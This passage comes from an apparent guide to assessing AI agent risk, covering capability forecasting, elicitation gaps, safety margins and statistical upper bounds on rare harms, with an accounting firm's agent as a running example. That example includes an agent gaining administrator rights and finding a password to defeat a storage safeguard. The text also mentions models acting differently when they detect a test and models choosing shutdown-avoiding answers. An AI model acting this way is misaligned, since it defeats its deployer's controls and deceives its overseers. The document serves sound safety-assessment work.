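Suppose an agent would need ten steps to gain administrator rights at the firm, and the firm will not use an agent that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts. The limit corresponds to a success rate of about 74% per step. The supplier's last three models scored 50%, 60% and 70% per step, so the next may well score 80% and exceed the limit. The firm can predict this if the supplier recorded the steps separately. If the supplier recorded only completed attempts, the firm would see success rates of 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%, and might reasonably expect several more models before the limit was reached. Scoring the steps after the jump could still explain it, but would come too late to prevent any harm.

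The dangerous level is often harder to establish than the trend. If the agent found a shortcut with only five steps, the current model would succeed 17% of the time at 70% per step. If it could retry each failed step once, its success rate per step would rise to 91%, and it would complete all ten steps 39% of the time. Either change would put even the current model well over the limit. The firm therefore needs to study its own systems as well as the supplier's scores.

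A forecaster has to choose the right ability to track, because nobody can extrapolate a trend for an ability they have not thought to measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which draws on earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues, describes language models as highly predictable in general, because they improve with scale, but highly unpredictable in which capabilities emerge and when.

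### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers can predict a large model's average error on ordinary text quite accurately by training smaller models first, but its performance on a specific task is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on tasks followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, a straight line through the results for small models would have been a poor guide. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely.

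Researchers have since improved on simple curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging a model's errors across many different words hides too much, and that no single type of curve fits every task, because performance improves steadily on some, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. The paper instead trains a neural network to predict task performance from the errors on individual words. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44% better than those from fitting S-shaped curves. This is a substantial gain over another method, but an assessor would need to know how wrong the predictions could be on the specific dangerous task being assessed.

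Other researchers predict task performance from the average error instead of from size or compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that average error and task performance correspond closely even when the model's design changes, as long as the training data stay the same. Many developers change the data for each new model, so they cannot rely on that relationship.

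*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes an earlier method, which uses the fact that fine-tuning (a little further training on a specific task) makes an ability appear in smaller models. The researchers fine-tuned small models, observed how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and extrapolated to models without fine-tuning. They could predict that point using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. But they did not know why fine-tuning shifts the point, and they warned that the method might work less well for agents, which combine many skills. A tenfold increase in compute in one step would also be well outside the range in which the method had worked.

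### Forecasts from earlier models and related tests

Forecasters can also extrapolate from models that already exist. Because individual tests become too easy, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many of them into one scale of capability. On this scale, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to the paper, a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after that date were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the earlier data did not reflect this change in method.

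*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast in February 2025 how well AI models would score in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it predicted a score of 54% if testers made little effort to get the best out of the models and 87% if they made more. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the figures were 55% and 66%. The assumption about effort alone moved the first forecast by 33 percentage points. Even with strong effort assumed, the date at which a model would reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified had a central estimate of March 2026 and a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A risk manager who needed protections ready in time would have had to plan for October 2025, eight months after the forecast.

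The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more than once revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking capabilities are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 80%. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, that estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate would multiply the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

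AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range showed that the past data were consistent, but the check could not show how far the next model would depart from them. An assessor who used the range as the margin of error for a forecast would have been badly misled.

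There is also little public data behind such forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, could match figures for training resources and capability for only seven systems, and most of the substantive measurements came from a single research programme. It recommends backtesting, in which forecasters apply their method to old data and compare the predictions with what happened. A record of past errors would give an assessor an evidence-based margin to add to the next forecast, even for a model with no track record.

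For now, forecasts are useful for deciding which abilities to test and how soon. They have been wrong too often, usually by underestimating capabilities, to serve as upper-bound estimates without direct tests of the actual model.

### Testing broadly enough

Assessors who test only for the abilities they have listed will miss any others. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, therefore asks developers who sign it to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. It also lists 14 kinds of capability that could create serious risk, including hacking, manipulation, long-term planning, evading human oversight and using tools. The list is not exhaustive, but assessors can check their own lists against it for obvious omissions.

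The firm would test its agent on filing and sending documents, but it should also find out whether the agent can write and run programs, recognise passwords, imitate colleagues or talk an employee into granting it access. If the firm discovers such an ability, it has to revise its harm pathways. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises developers to check for capabilities beyond the planned ones, then revisit earlier steps of the risk assessment in light of them.

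Tests of separate skills may still miss what a system can do by combining them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations, in which testers act out much of a harmful scenario from start to finish. For a biological attack, novices might attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, so testers can measure how much the model improves their success rate. Such tests are expensive, but unlike scores on separate skills, they provide direct evidence about the dangerous level of capability.

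The tests must also be difficult enough for the model to fail some of them. If it passes everything, the testers have established only a lower bound on its ability. This happens often. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". In AISI's main set of hacking tasks, only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The best models solved almost all of those six, so AISI could not say how much more they could do.

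### Measured elicitation gaps

A model may also fail a test that it could pass with better prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test performance and what it can do with these improvements.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measured this gap for GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as programming, cybersecurity and research (METR, 2024). It compared the original model with two later versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools. It then added its own improvements, including better tools and a second model that chose the most promising of eight possible actions at each step.

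More recently, AISI has studied how results depend on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) an agent may process before the test ends. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million improved performance on hacking tasks by much more.

| What changed | Before | After | Measured by |
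|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 | 5% of tasks | 30% of tasks | METR |
| METR's added tools, prompts and choice of actions | 30% of tasks | 38% of tasks (not statistically significant) | METR |
| More tokens for one recent model | Time horizon of about 40 minutes | About 4 hours | AISI |
| More tokens for models at the frontier | Time horizon of about 2 hours | About 14 hours | AISI |

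METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well. AISI's results suggest that this no longer holds, at least for hacking. In METR's experiment, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. It also found that no model could use fewer than 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. An elicitation gap measured on one generation of models is therefore likely to underestimate the gap for the next.

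The gap also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it works. The firm's agent can easily tell whether a password has worked, but may get no signal that it has sent a file to the wrong client. More tokens might therefore make it much better at getting past the firm's security without making it much more careful.

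Another way to express the gap is as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques and found that most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So people who cannot afford to train an advanced model may still be able to make one considerably more capable after its release.

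### How to elicit a model's abilities

METR (2024) published a procedure for getting closer to a model's full ability. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the ability to reason in writing. If several versions exist, they use the one that performs best. They improve the setup on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks to avoid merely tailoring the agent to the questions. Finally, they read every failed run and decide why it failed.

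| Reason for failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and repeat the run, or count it as a success |
| Trade-off: a fix would help here but might do harm on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the problem on the practice tasks and accept remaining failures, or treat it as spurious |
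| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Try to fix the problem on the practice tasks, then accept remaining failures |

These decisions can change the result considerably. Suppose the firm's agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts to gain administrator rights. Of the 80 failures, 30 are refusals, 10 are software crashes, and in the other 40 the agent tried and failed. The raw score is 20%, but counting refusals and crashes as successes raises it to 60%. The higher score is deliberately pessimistic, since the agent would have failed some of those attempts anyway, but it is the right choice for an upper estimate unless the firm can fix the problems and repeat the runs.

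METR adds several checks. A low score on easy tasks may mean that the setup is poor, while a much higher score on practice tasks than on test tasks suggests that testers have tailored the agent too closely to the practice tasks. At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. This last check is valuable because an outside team can try to beat the result and may prove the declaration wrong. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

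Testers also have to decide how much effort is enough. The European Commission asks developers to at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have in normal use. It considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations and wants testers to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that performance can always be improved further, and calls how much effort is appropriate an open question.

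Developers may be vague about how their testing effort would match that of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for explaining this. The developer had named its techniques, including fine-tuning and teams of agents, but not the resources it assumed attackers would have. Unless a developer states a budget in hours, money or compute, nobody outside the company can judge whether the test was strong enough.

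The firm probably cannot fine-tune its supplier's model, so it should ask the supplier for results from fine-tuned versions and concentrate on tests with its own tools and documents. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whether the supplier or the firm runs it.

### Setting a safety margin

Even thorough elicitation will leave some gap between measured and actual capabilities. A safety margin allows for this error by keeping the measured level some distance below the level judged dangerous. The European Commission's text requires a margin, which should account for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that fail, but it does not give a number. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company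 release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, which also left the size of the margin to judgement.

An assessor can make the margin explicit by multiplying the measured level by the improvements that could still occur:

upper estimate = measured level × elicitation gap × growth before the next test.

Suppose the firm's security consultants estimate that an expert would need ten hours to break through the agent's restrictions and reach every archive. In a cheap test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the agent has a time horizon of one hour. In AISI's results, a limit of 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models about sevenfold. The firm will test again in six months, and its supplier may replace the underlying model before then. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, six months adds a factor of 2.4. The upper estimate is

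1 hour × 7 × 2.4 = about 17 hours,

well above the dangerous level, although the measured result looked ten times too low to matter. For the upper estimate to stay below ten hours, the agent would have had to score less than about 35 minutes.

This estimate may still be too low. The time horizon here is the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time. An agent that succeeded in one attempt out of ten could also do great damage, so the firm should base its estimate on the longer tasks that the agent completes only occasionally. Both factors are also best estimates, drawn from other models and from tasks that may differ from the firm's. If the firm wants a more cautious result, it should again adjust the product of the two factors, not each factor separately.

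The firm could reduce the margin by running the expensive test itself. If the agent's score stopped rising between 10 million and 50 million tokens, the firm could use the measured value and drop most of the factor of seven. If the score was still rising when the test ended, then by AISI's reasoning it would be only a lower bound. AISI also notes that beyond some point testers pay for tokens that add nothing. But with a smaller token budget, the firm has to add a larger margin and may have to reject an agent that is in fact safe enough.

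### When to test again

If capability doubles every T months and a margin allows for growth by a factor of M, the margin runs out after T × log₂(M) months, and the assessor has to test again by then. A margin of 1.7 would have lasted about six months at the growth rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but only about three and a half at the faster rate it estimated three months later. An assessor who had set a six-month interval and never revised the growth rate would have had no margin for about the last two and a half months.

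Testing at set time intervals is therefore best used as a backstop to tests triggered by changes in the system. For developers training a new model, Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend increasing compute, data or model size in increments, with adversarial testing after each one, but they do not specify there how large the increments should be. The fine-tuning method could predict emergence only up to four times the compute in advance, so larger increments would be hard to justify by forecasting alone. Smaller increments would be safer for abilities that nobody has tried to forecast.

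The European Commission asks for lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, tokens available or access to tools. A developer must also update its full risk report if the model's capabilities change materially. If the change is deliberate, the developer must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Anthropic's current policy sets an interval of three to six months for its general risk reports, and adds a separate analysis whenever the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The company has to run at least some tests to know whether that analysis is required.

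The firm could miss new capabilities if it retests only when the version number changes. AISI received a later version of a model it had already tested, under the same name, and this version completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. The firm's supplier might also update the agent's model without announcing it. The firm should ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates, and run a short set of difficult tasks every week to detect unannounced ones. It should also test again before giving the agent a new tool, a wider permission or a higher token limit, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

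## Calculating an upper bound on the likelihood of harm

Capability tests show which harms an agent could cause, but not how often it would cause them in ordinary work. The firm can already estimate one such rate by multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps in the archive pathway, which gives a 1 in 200,000 chance per task that the agent wrongly deletes an archive, whether or not staff can restore it. But this is only a best estimate, and two of the four probabilities depend on behaviour the firm has not measured. To get an upper bound, the firm can run the agent on realistic tasks and count the failures.

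Suppose the agent completes 10,000 tasks under supervision without wrongly deleting a client's files. A high rate of wrongful deletion is then implausible, although the agent could still delete files wrongly. The firm can calculate how high the true rate could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a wrong deletion on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

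(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than a few dozen tasks, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the shortcut in a medical journal in 1983, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 30 operations without the complication, the exact bound is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%, so the surgeon cannot rule out a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

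For the firm's 10,000 tasks, the bound is 3 in 10,000. In a million tasks, the agent could delete files about 300 times, but only five times if the pathway estimate is right. The test result is compatible with both. To lower the bound to 1 in 200,000, the firm would need 600,000 tasks without a deletion, or three years' work at its planned volume. Until then, it would have to find other evidence or cap the number of tasks.

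The 95% means that an agent with a rate above 3 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The chance that an agent with a clean run is below the bound can be lower than 95%, because it also depends on how common bad agents are. Suppose 95 of every 100 agents on the market delete files in 4 of 10,000 tasks, and the other five never do. Each bad agent has a 1.8% chance of a clean run, so on average 1.7 bad agents pass along with the five good ones. About a quarter of the agents that pass then have a rate above the bound.

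An assessor who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% can use a numerator of 4.6 instead of 3. Checking many harms at once also calls for a larger numerator. If the firm sets a 95% bound for each of 20 independent harms, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64%. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the 20 harms raises the numerator to about 6, so doubling every bound gives the firm 95% confidence in the whole set.

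### What one failure does to the bound

If the agent deletes a file once during the test, the firm has to find the rate at which one deletion or none would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

For large n the solution is 4.74/n. Further failures raise the numerator again.

| Wrong deletions | Numerator | Bound after 10,000 tasks | Total tasks needed for a bound of 3 in 10,000 |
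|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 15,800 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 17.0 in 10,000 | 56,500 |

One failure raises the simple estimate (failures divided by tasks) from zero to 1 in 10,000, but raises the upper bound by only 58%. The bound changes proportionally less because it already allowed for the possibility that the system could have avoided failure by luck.

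The firm should choose the number of tasks before it starts. If it plans 10,000 and adds 5,800 more only when it sees one deletion, it gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would pass the first stage 5% of the time and the second stage another 2.6%, so the firm would have about 92% confidence instead of 95%. Repairing the agent after the deletion and still counting the earlier tasks would be a worse mistake, since those tasks are evidence about an agent the firm no longer uses.

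### How much testing severe harms require

A bound of 3/n falls slowly as n grows, and for the most severe harms the necessary n can be impractically large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran one copy of the software, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

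Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models. To use one, they test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate to the finished version. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the trend, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

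Butler and Finelli did identify one favourable case, a system that rarely has to act but that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would wait 1.3 years for a failure. Few control systems work like that, but the accounting firm's agent comes closer, because the firm can run many copies at once on simulated files. At $1 a task, the 3 million tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in a million would cost $3 million, which may be worth paying when one lost archive costs $20 million. But someone also has to check each result, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that this often takes longer than running the program.

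Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the fleet's death rate matched that of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

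Less severe harms are easier to bound. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would put the upper bound on a self-driving car's injury rate at roughly the human rate. But a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate unless the assessor knows how the two are related, and a new kind of driver may have different kinds of crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone. However, they counted the miles driven as the only evidence, and assessors usually know something about a system before they test it.

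### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it after the test. Good evidence that the agent is reliable lowers the bound, and evidence that similar agents have been unreliable raises it.

The choice of prior matters when a test produces no failures. Statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, one that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives the firm a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, while another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.9 in 10,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should use a prior that represents what they know, because these supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice.

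The paper also warns that using a cautious upper bound in later calculations can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a firm knows that its clerks wrongly delete files in 2 of 10,000 tasks. Under the prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the agent's expected rate is 1 in 10,000 and its upper bound is 3 in 10,000. If the firm compared the clerks' average with the agent's upper bound, it would choose the clerks and expect twice as many deletions as with the agent. The firm should use the upper bound to decide whether an agent is safe enough to use at all, but compare the full range of possible rates for each option when choosing between two.

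Few assessors can justify a complete prior, however. They might defend the statement that a rate is probably below 1 in 200,000, but not a separate probability for every rate up to 100%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, describe conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the part of the prior that assessors can defend. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed bound. After n tasks without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p (for any p above ε) is at least

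θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In this worst case, a good agent has a rate of exactly ε, so its clean run counts as little as possible in its favor. A bad agent has a rate just above p, which gives it the best chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the firm's target is the pathway estimate of 1 in 200,000. After 10,000 clean tasks, the bound depends strongly on how confident the firm was beforehand.

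| Confidence before the test that the target was met | 95% upper bound after the test | Deletions in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 in 10,000 | Up to about 80 |
| 50% | 3.0 in 10,000 | Up to about 300 |
| 10% | 5.2 in 10,000 | Up to about 520 |

If the firm starts with even odds, it gets almost the same answer as the rule of three gives. Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar range for driverless cars. Assessors who were 90% confident before testing that a car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver. If they were 10% confident, they would need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's estimate was 275 million.

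The reduction from 300 possible deletions to 80 therefore depends entirely on whether the firm can justify its 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The firm's equivalent is the storage system that refuses most deletions. But the agent that searched for an administrator's password showed how a new ability could defeat that safeguard. The firm would have to rule this out before claiming 90% confidence. More testing also cannot make up for an undemanding target. The method never supports a bound below ε, however many tasks the agent completes, because the firm has given no reason to believe that the rate is lower.

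Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another. If the firm wants to know the chance that the next 200,000 tasks all go well, it has to find the worst-case prior for that claim instead of reusing the one that gave its upper bound.

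*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more troubling problem, using the example of a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one scenario, the assessor had reached 95% confidence in the monitor when it failed once. If the log recorded only "a failure", enough further operation without failure could restore the 95%. If the log recorded which kind of failure it was, the assessor's confidence dropped to zero and no amount of further operation without failure could restore it.

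This happened because the assessor had assumed a minimum rate for failures overall, but not for each kind. A good monitor might then never make the particular error in the log, so in the worst case only a bad monitor could have made it. Assessors can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure separately. The less detailed log made the monitor look better, so assessors should be wary of drawing reassuring conclusions from vague records. The firm should therefore log what the agent deleted and why, as well as the number of deletions.

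### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each task produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from each query by sending it to the model many times. The paper calls the share of attempts in which the model misbehaves the query's elicitation probability. A query that looks harmless on one attempt may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. A large deployment will also include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

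Their forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each of these probabilities p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
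4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, and read off the highest elicitation probability to expect there.

As an example of the extrapolation, suppose the firm repeats each of 1,000 test tasks many times. For simplicity, the line passes through two measured points instead of ten.

| Riskiest share of tasks | Chance that the agent deletes files | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | At least 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
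| 1 in 1,000 | At least 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | At least 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | At least 1 in 50 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | At least 1 in 18 | Forecast |

The riskiest task in the firm's test had only about a 0.1% chance of a wrong deletion, but among a million tasks, the firm should expect the riskiest to have about a 5% chance. It could look for what the high-risk tasks have in common and stop the agent from accepting that kind of task.

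Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of only the most extreme, was too low 72% of the time. They also gave a model many sets of instructions and forecast how often it would pick multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, again with fairly small errors.

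These forecasts are useful, but they are not 95% upper bounds, since about a third of them were too low. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. An assessor could add a margin based on such past errors, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges to future work.

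The evidence also has limits. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without repeated sampling. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, so the firm's forecast from 1,000 tasks to a million is at the limit of what they tested. And they always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but people who want to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail.

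### Successors in 2026

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of attempts for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves often, sample from it, and weight each output by how likely the real model is to produce it relative to the altered one. Suppose an altered agent deletes files in one run out of ten, and each of those runs is 1,000 times less likely with the real agent. The real agent's estimated rate is then 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples.

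Their results also show that a single attempt can miss harmful behaviour. They sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Importance sampling can still give an estimate too low to serve as an upper bound, because a small sample may miss the real model's misbehaviour if the unsafe version rarely misbehaves in the same way. It also requires access to the model's internals, so the firm would have to ask its supplier to do the work.

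OpenAI has concentrated on making tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting trends does not establish an upper bound, however, and the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages (*OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding*, 2026). It also requires records of an earlier model's use, which may not include tasks that only the new model can perform.

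Other researchers have adapted engineering methods that search step by step for increasingly extreme behaviour. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can be biased or return zero for very rare events. A zero is especially dangerous if an assessor takes it to mean the system is safe. When an estimator returns zero, the firm should instead use an upper bound calculated from the number of tasks it ran.

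### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations rely on assumptions about the test. The firm can use the rule of three to work out how much its bound of 3 in 10,000 would change if any one of them were false.

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 tasks involve files from only 50 clients, and the agent either handles all of a client's files correctly or makes the same mistake with every one. The firm then has 50 trials instead of 10,000, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, almost 200 times the bound for independent tasks. The appropriate bound probably lies between the two. The firm can reduce the problem by testing the agent on files from more clients and of more types.

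Even slight doubt that test results are independent can limit the confidence gained from a long run of clean tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled an assessor who saw a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. As clean tests accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the software rose at first but then fell towards zero. In the extreme case, where every test has the same result as the one before, software that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. After a very long clean run, a sceptical assessor should therefore suspect that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed, and more tests of the same kind cannot settle whether this is so.

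Test conditions also have to resemble real use. In the firm's ordinary work, one task in ten involves tidying stored files. If only one in a hundred did so during the test, the agent has completed 100 tidying tasks instead of 1,000. If it deletes files only while tidying, the bound is 3 in 100 for those tasks and 3 in 1,000 for all tasks, ten times the original figure. For a kind of task that the test left out, the firm can't set a bound below 100%. If such tasks make up 1% of real work, the overall bound rises to about 1%, or 10,000 deletions in a million tasks.

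Small differences can invalidate a test. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. They advise readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

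Testing agents with simulated tools leaves another gap. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that would change something return invented responses, so the tests do not cover side effects or lasting changes to the bank's systems. This approach suits a first check for faulty behaviour, but for the accounting firm a deletion is a lasting change, so at least some tests should use working copies of the real storage system.

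The firm must also notice the deletions. If reviewers detect only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). The firm can estimate d by deliberately deleting some files and counting how many the reviewers report. If they report 30 of 40, d is 75% and the bound rises to 4 in 10,000. If the test also had too few tidying tasks, as above, the two corrections multiply and the bound is 40 in 10,000, before any allowance for mistakes elsewhere in the assessment. Comparing complete lists of files before and after each task would catch more deletions than waiting for someone to notice that a document is missing.

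Even serious events can go unrecorded. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that official figures may omit 25% of road injuries and 60% of crashes. Supervision can also hide failures. When a trained operator takes control of a driverless car, developers have to work out afterwards whether the car would otherwise have crashed. If a supervisor stops the agent just before a deletion, the firm should count the deletion as if it had happened, unless it can show that the agent would have stopped itself.

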